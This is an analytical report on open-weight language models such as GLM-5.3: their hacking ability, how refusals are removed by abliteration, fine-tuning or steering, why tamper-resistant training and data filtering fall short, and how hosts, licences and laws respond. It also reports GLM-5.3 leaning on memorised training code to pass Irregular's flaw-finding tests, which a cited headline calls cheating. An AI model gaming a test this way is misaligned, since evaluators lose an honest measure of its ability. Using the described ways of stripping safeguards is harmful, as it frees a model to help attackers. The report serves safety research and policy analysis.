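Open-weight models improved quickly on this benchmark. Unlike Anthropic, CAISI gives credit for partial progress, so their scores are not comparable. On CAISI's scale, GLM-5.2 scored 21% in July and Mythos Preview scored 57%. CAISI later found that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, scored 32%.

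Anthropic ran two further tests. On 100 randomly chosen tasks from an internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. In the other test, a human expert worked with GLM-5.3 for a day but gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic told the browser's maker about the flaws.

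Anthropic competes with Z.AI and gains if customers and governments come to see open-weight models as dangerous, but other sources partly support its findings. On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber work, and put it about four months behind the best American models. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). CAISI isn't neutral about Chinese competition either, though it doesn't sell models.

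The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust some benchmark scores. It hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used code it remembered from training in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Remembering the original code makes it much easier to notice what has changed. ExploitBench could have a similar weakness, since all its flaws are public, but memory can't explain the discovery of the unknown browser flaws. Irregular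 had also seen closed models use remembered code.

Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's testers used simple techniques to get GLM-5.3 to cooperate with simulated attacks in 64% to 100% of attempts, and that none of these techniques worked on safeguarded Claude models.

### Has GLM-5.3 led to serious attacks?

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on 6 October 2026 that little had changed, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights became public. Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. He accepted that it had reached the level of ability people associated with Mythos. If Anthropic had released Mythos by accident, he wrote, the world would probably have seen more incidents but come through more or less all right. According to Blog Donweb's summary of his post, he thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

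This is a fair challenge to anyone who expected immediate disaster. But five weeks is a short time for someone to plan and carry out an attack, for the victim to notice it, and for anyone to work out which model the attacker used. That last step may never happen. Lambert himself said he had a lot to learn about cybersecurity and that the real answer would take years.

He also observed that most publicly known attacks involving AI used closed models. That is true, but closed models are also the ones whose developers can see what users do, and Anthropic and other American developers publish reports on attackers they have caught. If criminals switch from Claude to private copies of GLM-5.3, the number of documented attacks could fall even if the number of actual attacks stayed the same.

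Later articles on GLM-5.3, by Pogorelec and AsiaOne at the end of October and by 日本時事新聞 in November, describe laboratory tests, not attacks on real victims. Lambert's observation therefore seems to have held for at least another month, though it still has the same weakness.

Fasano and colleagues made a narrower claim than the one he disputes. They wrote that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the abilities available to malicious actors, which can be true well before anyone uses those abilities successfully. Baker's comment about skill suggests why there might be a delay. A criminal group has to learn to run a large model, direct it and make money from a break-in, and a better model helps with only some of that.

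### How much harm does removing refusals add?

The added harm of an altered model is the harm people do with it minus the harm the same people would have done without it. A scammer without the altered model could still use the original version, reword the request, try a hosted chatbot or write the script himself.

In Lin and colleagues' tests, abliterated models answered 68% of harmful requests, compared with about 13% for the original models. The edit got about 55 more of every 100 requests answered. But people rarely give up after one refusal. If rewording got half of the refused requests answered on both versions, the difference would shrink to about 28 per 100. Some of those additional answers would be wrong or available from a search engine, and most people who received a correct one would never act on it.

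The effect of removing refusals also depends on the request. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 openly malicious requests, the unaltered model refused most of them. CAISI then gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same sort of technical work without the stated bad intent, and it refused none. The official version of GLM-5.3 also refused nothing in Irregular's 13 simulated attacks. Removing refusals can add very little when a model already complies. It should matter more for requests that are hard to disguise, such as detailed questions about biological weapons, and for people who don't know how to disguise their requests.

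For hacking, publishing a model's weights probably adds more harm than removing its refusals, because nobody can ban the user of a private copy. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that private copies could transform cybercrime because they can help with many stages of an attack at once. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin made a similar point to Axios and added that attackers can train a private copy on their particular targets.

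Publishing one model's weights may add harm only temporarily, because other capable models will follow. A June 2026 column in Lawfare called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommended strengthening defences. If a similar model would have come out three months later anyway, the first release added three months of harm. That harm could still be serious if defenders needed those months to repair their software.

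Heretic's developer, Weidmann, defends unrestricted models with arguments that don't depend on the amount of harm. He told NPR that AI is a tool for retrieving information, much like a search engine, and that criminals use it because criminals use tools. The search engine comparison works for a question about chemistry, but less well for a model that can build and test an exploit by itself. He also said that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structure forever".

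Mythos Preview lends that argument some support. Anthropic chose which organisations could use it, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Everyone else had to wait for a comparable model. Anthropic intended the delay to give defenders a head start, and fixing those flaws also protected people who never had access. But Hugging Face's experience suggests that a private company can misjudge who needs protection, and from what, just when a defender needs help.

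## Can a downloadable model be made to resist modification?

No published method reliably keeps a downloadable model refusing harmful requests once a skilled person tries to modify it. Developers have had more success leaving dangerous knowledge out of models, at least in biology, although users can supply some of the missing knowledge.

Hardening a model's refusals leaves its knowledge intact, so anyone who gets past the refusals can use all of it. A model that was never trained on a subject may be of little help with it even if it doesn't refuse. The user would have to train it on the subject, which takes suitable material as well as skill.

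The developer gets only one attempt at protecting the model, while people who want to alter it can take years, use methods invented after its release, and share whatever works. If each attempt to alter it had a 5% chance of success, fifty independent attempts would have a 92% chance of producing at least one altered model, which everyone else could then download.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers state exactly what a safeguard can withstand, as safe manufacturers do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means a safe resists an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. This is good advice, but a safe only has to hold until somebody notices the burglar, whereas nobody will interrupt a person working on a downloaded model.

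### Hardening the refusals

Fine-tuning changes a model in steps, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch of examples. A few steps can be enough to remove ordinary refusals. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make the weights a bad starting point for this process.

The best-known version is TAR, introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). TAR first scrambles the activations that hazardous text produces. It then repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the attack recovers as little as possible. The paper reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of real fine-tuning, and concluded that progress on the problem was "tractable".

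Other defences are aimed at abliteration, which depends on finding the refusal direction and removing it. Young reviews several:

- Training the model while its refusal direction is missing, so that it learns to refuse without it. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, this cut the success rate of removal from 53% to 10%.
- Spreading the refusal signal over more of the answer. Abliteration then lowered refusals by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary models.
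- Adding decoy directions, so that the usual calculation finds the wrong one. This cut the success rate of an attack with Heretic from 88.7% to 18%.
- Accepting that the model will answer, and training it to give false answers to hazardous requests.

These gains are large, but each defence was tested against the kind of attack it was designed for. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including the one trained without its refusal direction, against nine attacks, most of them forms of fine-tuning. At least one attack worked well on every model. Young also cites a study in which a simple form of abliteration succeeded 79% to 98% of the time on models defended against fine-tuning, compared with 99% on a model with no defence.

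Some attacks, such as steering a model away from refusal, leave its weights unchanged. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* notes that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources than fine-tuning takes, so a defence needs more than resistance to fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) proposes including abliteration in safety training, but warns that safeguards remain vulnerable if the harmful knowledge is still in the model.

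### Small changes that reverse the result

Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and an earlier defence called RepNoise, using the models that the original researchers had released. They used only the kinds of attack that those researchers claimed the defences could withstand.

Qi and colleagues tested TAR using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, on which guessing scores 25%. The original TAR paper reported that two fine-tuning attacks failed completely and that a third raised the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. The best run of every attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. The original results weren't wrong, since they fell within the range of the new ones, but an attacker can run an attack five times and keep the best result.

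Other small changes had similar effects. Training with a standard software package broke both defences more consistently than training with the original researchers' own software. The first version of the TAR model scored at chance when given the questions as plain text, but above 45% when given them in chat format. It had apparently kept much of the knowledge that TAR was supposed to remove.

A second version fixed that problem but often answered harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on school maths problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model. It was also more likely to help with some other kinds of harmful request, perhaps because the new training had overwritten some of the old refusals. This damage would make the model unfit for release, however well it resisted tampering.

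Hossain and colleagues built their benchmark partly to stop such disagreements. They ran 40 trials of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, an attack can produce a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to be useful. They scored answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. The most harmful attack on each of the 21 models scored more than 0.74. Five of the models had published defences built in. TAR lowered the highest harm score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended version.

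Most of these models had at most 8 billion weights, but greater size doesn't seem to make a model more resistant. In a smaller test, the same attack scored 0.93 on a Llama model with 70 billion weights and 0.83 on one with 8 billion.

Some defences did work against a deliberately weak attack that used few training steps and mostly harmless data. In the best case, the score fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences could help a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents and doesn't want to lose the refusals by accident. They are much less useful against deliberate removal. Raising the cost from $5 to $5,000 would discourage many of the hobbyists who publish altered models, but one determined person or company could still supply everyone else.

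The nearest thing to a test outside the laboratory is GLM-5.3, whose hardening by Z.AI held for three days at most.

### Do newer models resist better?

Developers might be making refusals more durable without announcing it, and the creator of one method of removing refusals says older techniques increasingly fail on new models. Young tested this in November 2026 on five pairs of models, each with an earlier and a later release. Two pairs came from Alibaba's Qwen family and the others from Google's Gemma, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo and Mistral Small. Young edited every model with several methods, gave each method the same number of attempts, and counted how many of 972 harmful requests the edited models still refused. These requests had not been used to make the edits.

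Newer models did not consistently refuse more than older ones. With one group of methods, the newer model in a pair refused between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more than the older one. With another type of method, the difference ranged from 26 points less to 34 points more.

The 37-point increase was between the two OLMo releases, and it was the only increase clearly larger than the variation between runs. But the other type of method worked about equally well on both releases, so the newer OLMo resisted only one kind of edit. After editing with the first group of methods, the newer Gemma refused more requests than the older one only because of 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. On the public sets of requests, it refused slightly less often.

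All of these figures are rough. When Young repeated the edits on the smallest pair with a different random seed, the refusal rate typically changed by about 9 points, and once by 25. Young edited each of the larger models only once with each method. An automatic judge classified the responses as refusals or not, and nobody checked its classifications for the edited models by hand.

The study also limited how far an edit could change a model and how long the software could search for a good edit. Real users have no such limits. After Young's most successful edit, the newer OLMo still refused 10.8% of the requests. That model may be harder to edit, but somebody had already published a version that refused 0.7%, with little change in ability.

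### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build models that had never learned the biology most relevant to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on the same amount of text, varying mainly how much of this biology they filtered out.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to be checked further. A small classifier then determined which of the rest to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, about 8% of the total. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

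They measured what was left with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. Such tests can mislead. On the original version, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format, in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder format, and their general knowledge did not measurably decline.

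The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the biology they had missed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens. Casper and colleagues put the limit for other defences at several hundred steps when outsiders test them. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous topics.

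Training for 10,000 steps costs little. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates the cost at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little. They think good training material would be harder to find, since the dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how good the material would have to be. A group with its own biologists could assemble it more easily than a lone amateur, so the filter probably protects best against people with little expertise.

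A simpler way around filtering is to put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and let the models read the relevant summary before answering. The filtered models then did well, as did the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences worked when the researchers combined the summaries with fine-tuning.

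How much this matters depends on what the user already knows. Someone who can find and recognise the right paper may not need much help from a model. But a model can also search the web itself. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and suspect that the same is true of models. If so, a model that lacks knowledge of a field would remain at a disadvantage even with a search engine. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

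OpenAI had less encouraging results with filtering. When it trained gpt-oss, it reused an existing filter for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After the researchers removed both models' refusals, the two did about equally well on biology.

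This contradicts *Deep Ignorance* less than it seems to, because halving a dataset still leaves half of it, and the same facts often appear in many documents. The two OpenAI models also differed in other ways, so the comparison is loose. It does show that a developer can truthfully say it reduced the hazardous material in its training data and still release a model that knows the subject. *Deep Ignorance* is limited too, because its models were small, could not hold a conversation and answered only multiple-choice questions. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a leading open-weight model.

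### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking

Filtering suits knowledge that is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. For example, the details of how a particular virus spreads are in a limited number of papers, and a model is unlikely to work them out from unrelated text. Filtering doesn't suit general tendencies, such as being rude or agreeing to harmful requests, because these take no specialised knowledge and so there is no particular set of documents to remove. O'Brien and colleagues discuss attempts by others to filter out toxic text, which sometimes made the finished models easier to manipulate.

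Hacking combines specialised knowledge with skills that programmers use every day. One common flaw occurs when a program copies more data into a piece of memory than will fit. Programmers have to understand this flaw to avoid it, security staff to find it and attackers to exploit it. A filter strict enough to remove the subject would also remove programming textbooks, bug reports and the explanations that accompany security updates. The resulting model would write less secure code and be of little use for defence. Casper and colleagues list how to separate such closely related abilities as an open question, and give hacking and cybersecurity as their example.

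The gpt-oss study suggests that even a perfect filter for hacking texts might achieve little. Wallace and colleagues found that the model failed at hacking tasks mostly for reasons unrelated to security, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up on promising ideas. A model that is generally better at long programming tasks will make fewer of these mistakes, whether or not its developer wanted a better hacker, as Z.AI found with GLM-5.3.

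Dangerous biology can't be perfectly separated from harmless biology either. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed many harmless documents, and a medical researcher would notice what was missing. But most users could do without that material, whereas writing code is one of the main things people want from a language model.

### Testing an altered model before release

If users can remove a model's refusals, testing the version with refusals reveals little about the worst that people could do with it. Wallace and colleagues therefore altered gpt-oss themselves before OpenAI released it. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

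They first trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it did as well as before on science questions. They then trained one version on specialist material and on using a web browser, to make it as good as possible at biology. They trained another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles whose solution reveals a hidden piece of text.

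The biology version improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Overall it did about as well as o3 or slightly worse. o3 is a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" risk, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. In tests run with the outside organisation SecureBio, the biology version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1, then one of the best open-weight models.

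The hacking version hardly improved. When the task was to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The hacking version had web access but in 74% of cases never tried to use it. OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that neither version had reached the "High" level, and the company released the weights.

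OpenAI was judging its own product and wanted to release it, but it published details that others can criticise. The researchers admit that their training data was limited, and that restoring the biology data that had been filtered out might have produced a stronger model. They did not give the rival models the same training, so the comparison overstates gpt-oss's relative risk. The test shows only what was possible in August 2025, and people can combine the same weights with software and training methods that improve every year.

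Wallace and colleagues themselves point out a further problem with comparing a new release with existing ones. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look acceptable while the danger grows to a level that nobody would have approved in one step. They recommend judging the absolute risk as well.

Few other developers seem to do this kind of testing. In 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no public sign that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models with the safeguards removed. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Some developers may test privately. Outsiders can run similar tests after a release, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3, but by then nobody can withdraw the model.

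Such a test doesn't make a model harder to modify, but developers can use it before deciding whether to release the weights to find out if the model would be dangerous without its refusals.

### Locked models on phones and in browsers

Some models run on the user's device but are not meant for the user to alter. Google's Chrome browser can download Gemini Nano, a small model that web pages can use, and Apple includes a model with about 3 billion weights in recent iPhones. Apps can send these models text and receive answers, but the weights are stored on hardware the user owns.

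Encrypting the file protects it in storage. But the processor needs the decrypted weights to run the model, so the device must also have access to the key, and a person with full control of the device can look for the key or the weights in its memory. Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 popular Android apps in *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), and found that 41% of those containing a machine-learning model did not protect it at all. Using fairly simple methods, they extracted the models from 66% of the apps that did protect them. Those were mostly small models for tasks such as recognising faces. In 2024, hobbyists copied Gemini Nano out of a test version of Chrome and converted it to run in other software.

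Secure hardware could protect a model better by keeping both the key and the decrypted weights where the device's owner can't read them, much as the Xbox One did with games. Casper and colleagues call this hardware locking. They doubt it would be practical for most developers, who would have to restrict their models to specialised chips, and expect it to be useful only in niche applications. Apple is better placed than most developers to use it because it designs both the iPhone and its processor.

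Even expensive chips can fail against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected modes of Intel and AMD server processors. They attached a device costing less than $1,000 to the computer's memory and recovered secret keys. The manufacturers had not designed these modes to withstand such physical attacks because servers normally sit in guarded data centres, whereas a phone's owner can open the device at home.

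A technique called homomorphic encryption also lets a computer run a model while its weights stay encrypted. Only the developer would be able to encrypt users' requests, so nobody could use the model without the developer's cooperation. According to Casper and colleagues, current systems can handle models with only tens of millions of weights. The larger gpt-oss model has over a thousand times as many.

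A developer could instead split the model, putting most of its layers on the user's device and keeping the rest on a server. The user would then have an incomplete copy, and the developer could refuse to process a request. But the device and the server would have to exchange data for every token, which would slow the model down, and attackers can reconstruct the part on the server if it is small. Nobody knows how large that part would have to be to prevent this in a leading model. The model would also stop working whenever the server was unavailable, which removes much of the reason to run it locally.

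All of these locks have to meet a higher standard than a console's. A copied game usually ran only on a modified console, so each player needed one. Weights copied from a single phone would run on any computer with enough memory, and anyone who had them could steer or edit them like those of any other open-weight model.

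## What have hosts, developers and governments done about modified models?

Hugging Face has removed at least one altered model that its publisher marketed for cyberattacks, but has left thousands of other altered models up. Many developers now choose licences that let people remove safeguards. Governments have mostly regulated the companies that train models, not the people who alter them. The clearest exceptions are laws against AI tools made to produce child sexual abuse images.

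### What Hugging Face removes

In 2022 Hugging Face's staff blocked access to GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an offensive message board, although the site had no content policy that covered the case. It now has such a policy, and ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes the May 2026 version, which bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" and content that attempts to generate malicious code.

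Whether Hugging Face's list covers a model without refusals depends largely on the word "designed". Such a model may write malware on request, but it will also write a murder scene, and its publisher may have intended neither. Hugging Face also reserves the right to act case by case against content outside its list, though ConductAtlas notes that the clause gives no criteria. Hugging Face has also described milder steps. It can make a model less visible, ask the owner to make it private, or gate it so that people have to accept conditions before downloading.

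In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose publisher had advertised it for offensive hacking. A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same publisher still offered another altered GLM-5.3 with gated access, which it claimed refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other publishers were advertising models for attacks, and one said its model had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

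Perhaps the host acts mainly on complaints, or on how a publisher describes a model. If it relies on descriptions, a publisher can avoid removal by choosing a blander name. Removing blatant advertisements is still somewhat useful, because a beginner looking for an attack tool will search for the words they contain, but the remaining models are just as capable as before.

The code host GitHub also considers a project's purpose. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy bans projects designed for making child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or nonconsensual sexual images, and GitHub considers how a project is configured and marketed. Its *Active Malware or Exploits* policy is much more permissive about security research. GitHub assumes that such research is well intentioned, and restricts software with both good and bad uses only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. A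 general tool for removing refusals fits the second policy better than the first.

A partner company automatically scans models uploaded to Hugging Face for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The scan protects people who download a model from viruses hidden in the file, but it does not test whether the model will write a virus on request. To test that, Hugging Face would have to run the model and ask it to write one. Doing this for more than 3 million models would be expensive, though Hugging Face could start with the few thousand that their publishers label as altered.

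Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder, but the announcement did not mention altered models. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open-weight models, so it gains from a large catalogue. But it also has more to lose than Hugging Face did if someone uses a model from the site in a serious attack, so it's hard to predict whether moderation will become stricter.

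### How much would a thorough takedown achieve?

If Hugging Face tried to remove every altered language model and had a 90% chance of removing each copy, independently of the others, about 30% of the models would still have a copy on the site. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found an average of 2.4 repackaged copies per original, or 3.4 copies per model including the original. The chance of removing all of a model's copies would therefore be 0.9^3.4, or about 70%. Nobody has measured the real removal rate, and 90% is probably too high.

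Under these assumptions, 30% is the most that could survive, because some models have many more copies than others and this lowers the share that survives. If nine of ten models exist only as the original and the tenth has 25 copies, the average is still 3.4 copies per model. Each of the nine has a 10% chance of surviving and the tenth has a 93% chance, so on average only about 18% of the ten survive. The share is lower because most of the copies are of one model, which would probably have survived with far fewer.

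The models that survived would tend to be the ones people want most. One producer's models average about 10.4 copies each, including the original, and a model with that many copies would have about a two-thirds chance of surviving.

The removals would not really be independent either, because a search that finds one copy of a model may find them all if they share a name. That would bring the surviving share closer to 10%. Hugging Face could also look for copies by fingerprint, as many sites do for known abuse images. But an exact fingerprint matches only identical files, and *EvoCache* (2026) found that repackaged copies are rarely identical. It examined 1,000 popular repositories and compared versions of the same model that different publishers had compressed with the same settings. In 724 of 738 groups, no two files were identical.

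Those were popular models in general, not altered ones, but altered models are repackaged with the same software. A fingerprint would therefore catch a re-upload of the same file, but usually not a fresh conversion. Banning the three accounts that made about half of the repackaged copies would quickly remove many files, but only until other people replaced them.

Copies elsewhere make a model easier to find than any of these figures suggest. If half of the models also had a copy on another site, 65% would still be available, counting the half with an outside copy and 30% of the rest. Even if Hugging Face removed all of these models, 50% would remain available elsewhere.

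Image models deleted from one site have already reappeared on another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing them, changed its policy and deleted at least 50,000 models designed to recreate the likeness of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which used a list of the deleted models from researchers at the University of Zurich, reported that users had uploaded about one in ten of them to Hugging Face. Such models are often small files that anyone can store, whereas a copy of GLM-5.3 takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Takedowns may therefore work better against the largest language models, because fewer people can afford to store a copy.

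### Licences rarely forbid removing safeguards

Some developers have used licence terms to restrict the removal of safeguards. Meta's acceptable use policy for its later Llama models forbids circumventing or removing safety measures, yet people have published many altered versions of Llama. Google's terms for early Gemma models prohibited attempts to override safety filters, but Google released Gemma 4 in 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such condition. Nvidia's Open Model License ended a user's rights if they bypassed a model's guardrails without adding comparable ones, but Nvidia left that clause out of the licence for some newer models.

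The licence for GLM-5.3 closely follows the permissive MIT licence and explicitly allows fine-tuning and derivative works, according to Noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article from an Italian technology company. Its one extra condition is that a company that sells access to the model and has revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months must first pass a security review by Z.AI. That covers the biggest cloud companies but not a startup such as Abliteration, which was selling an altered GLM-5.3 within days of the original's release. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which had almost five times as many downloads by 2 September, has a plain MIT licence.

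A licence that bans removing safeguards would at least let a developer ask Hugging Face to take down an altered copy. Suing would be harder, because many people who publish altered copies are anonymous and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights. No developer seems to have sued anyone for removing a model's refusals. Developers also release weights partly to win users, and a company that wants others to build on its model has little reason to choose a licence that worries their lawyers.

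### Delaying the weights

A developer has the most control before it publishes a model. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four steps during 2019, starting with the smallest version, to watch for misuse between releases. In 2025 it postponed the release of gpt-oss twice, the second time for more safety tests.

Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3 to harden the model and give defenders a head start. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during the delay. Z.AI also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs with a GLM model. It said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, although they did not find all of these during the delay. Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public.

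*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, describes these as temporary guardrails. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and can keep that requirement indefinitely. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models of this kind would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI's own test agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier.

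The delay may have been shorter than planned. Noze dates the release of the weights to 25 August, three days earlier than other reports do. If Noze is right, the delay lasted 11 days, and Abliteration's service appeared six days after the weights instead of three.

Even two weeks is a short time to repair software. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and users then need time to install the update. The delay probably helped the partners who took part but did little for everyone else. It also let Z.AI test the model while the company could still decide to keep the weights private.

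### Who answers for an altered model in Europe?

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that trained it. A provider must publish a summary of the training data, follow a copyright policy and keep technical documentation. Openly licensed models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they are classed as posing "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of those models must also assess and reduce the risk of serious harm.

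Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider too if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for models with systemic risk (a third of 10²⁵) and about 3.3 × 10²² for others (a third of 10²³).

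Refusal removal falls well below these limits. Anthropic used about 2,200 hours of graphics-processor time to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, including trial and error. Suppose each processor performed 10¹⁵ operations a second throughout, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. The total would be:

2,200 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 8 × 10²¹

That is about 1/4 of the lower limit and less than 1/400 of the higher one. An ordinary abliteration of a small model uses far less. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals therefore doesn't become its provider, regardless of what the altered version will do.

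A threshold based on computing makes sense for sparing the many small companies that adapt a model to their own documents, but it is a poor guide to danger because it ignores what the modification does. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the Commission could revise the threshold without amending the Act. Anyone who builds a product on a modified model still has to follow the Act's rules for that product.

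The original developer of a model with systemic risk has greater obligations. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice are expected to use safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, which no developer of open-weight models can yet promise. Meta declined to sign the code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers. It can also order them to withdraw a model from the market, but people who have already downloaded the model would still have their copies.

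Hosts have separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. They must let people report illegal content, and they can become liable if they know about it and leave it up. These duties have little effect on most altered language models, because no EU law makes a model illegal just for not refusing requests.

### Tools for making abuse images

Lawmakers have gone further where a tool has no lawful use. Offenders have adapted open-weight image models to produce sexual images of children, and a general ban on such images does not cover the software that makes them. The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The government also provided for authorised testers to check whether models can produce this material, because a developer running such tests could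 otherwise have broken the law.

In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to amend the AI Act to ban AI systems for generating child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban is due to apply from 2 December. The same agreement postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The US law does not cover the models used to make the images.

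*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research group AI Forensics tested nine of the top image tools on Hugging Face, and seven would undress a woman when given a plain prompt. It also reports that only 3% of tools had any moderation. Most image tools can also make harmless pictures, so prosecutors using these laws may struggle to prove that somebody designed one for abuse. This is much easier to prove for a small add-on file that its publisher trained on abuse images.

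### American rules and open weights

The US government can use export controls to stop a company from giving foreigners access to a model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It restored them on 1 July.

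This worked because Anthropic ran the models on its own servers. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right points, because developers lose control once the weights are public. US export rules also generally exempt already published technology. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but not openly published ones, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. None of these controls would stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model.

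The White House's testing framework reportedly excludes American open-weight models. The government described it to AI companies on 4 August 2026 and did not plan to publish it. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (新华网, 2026), a Chinese state news report based on US media, developers would voluntarily submit only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. The government might review open-weight models later if their abilities improved sharply.

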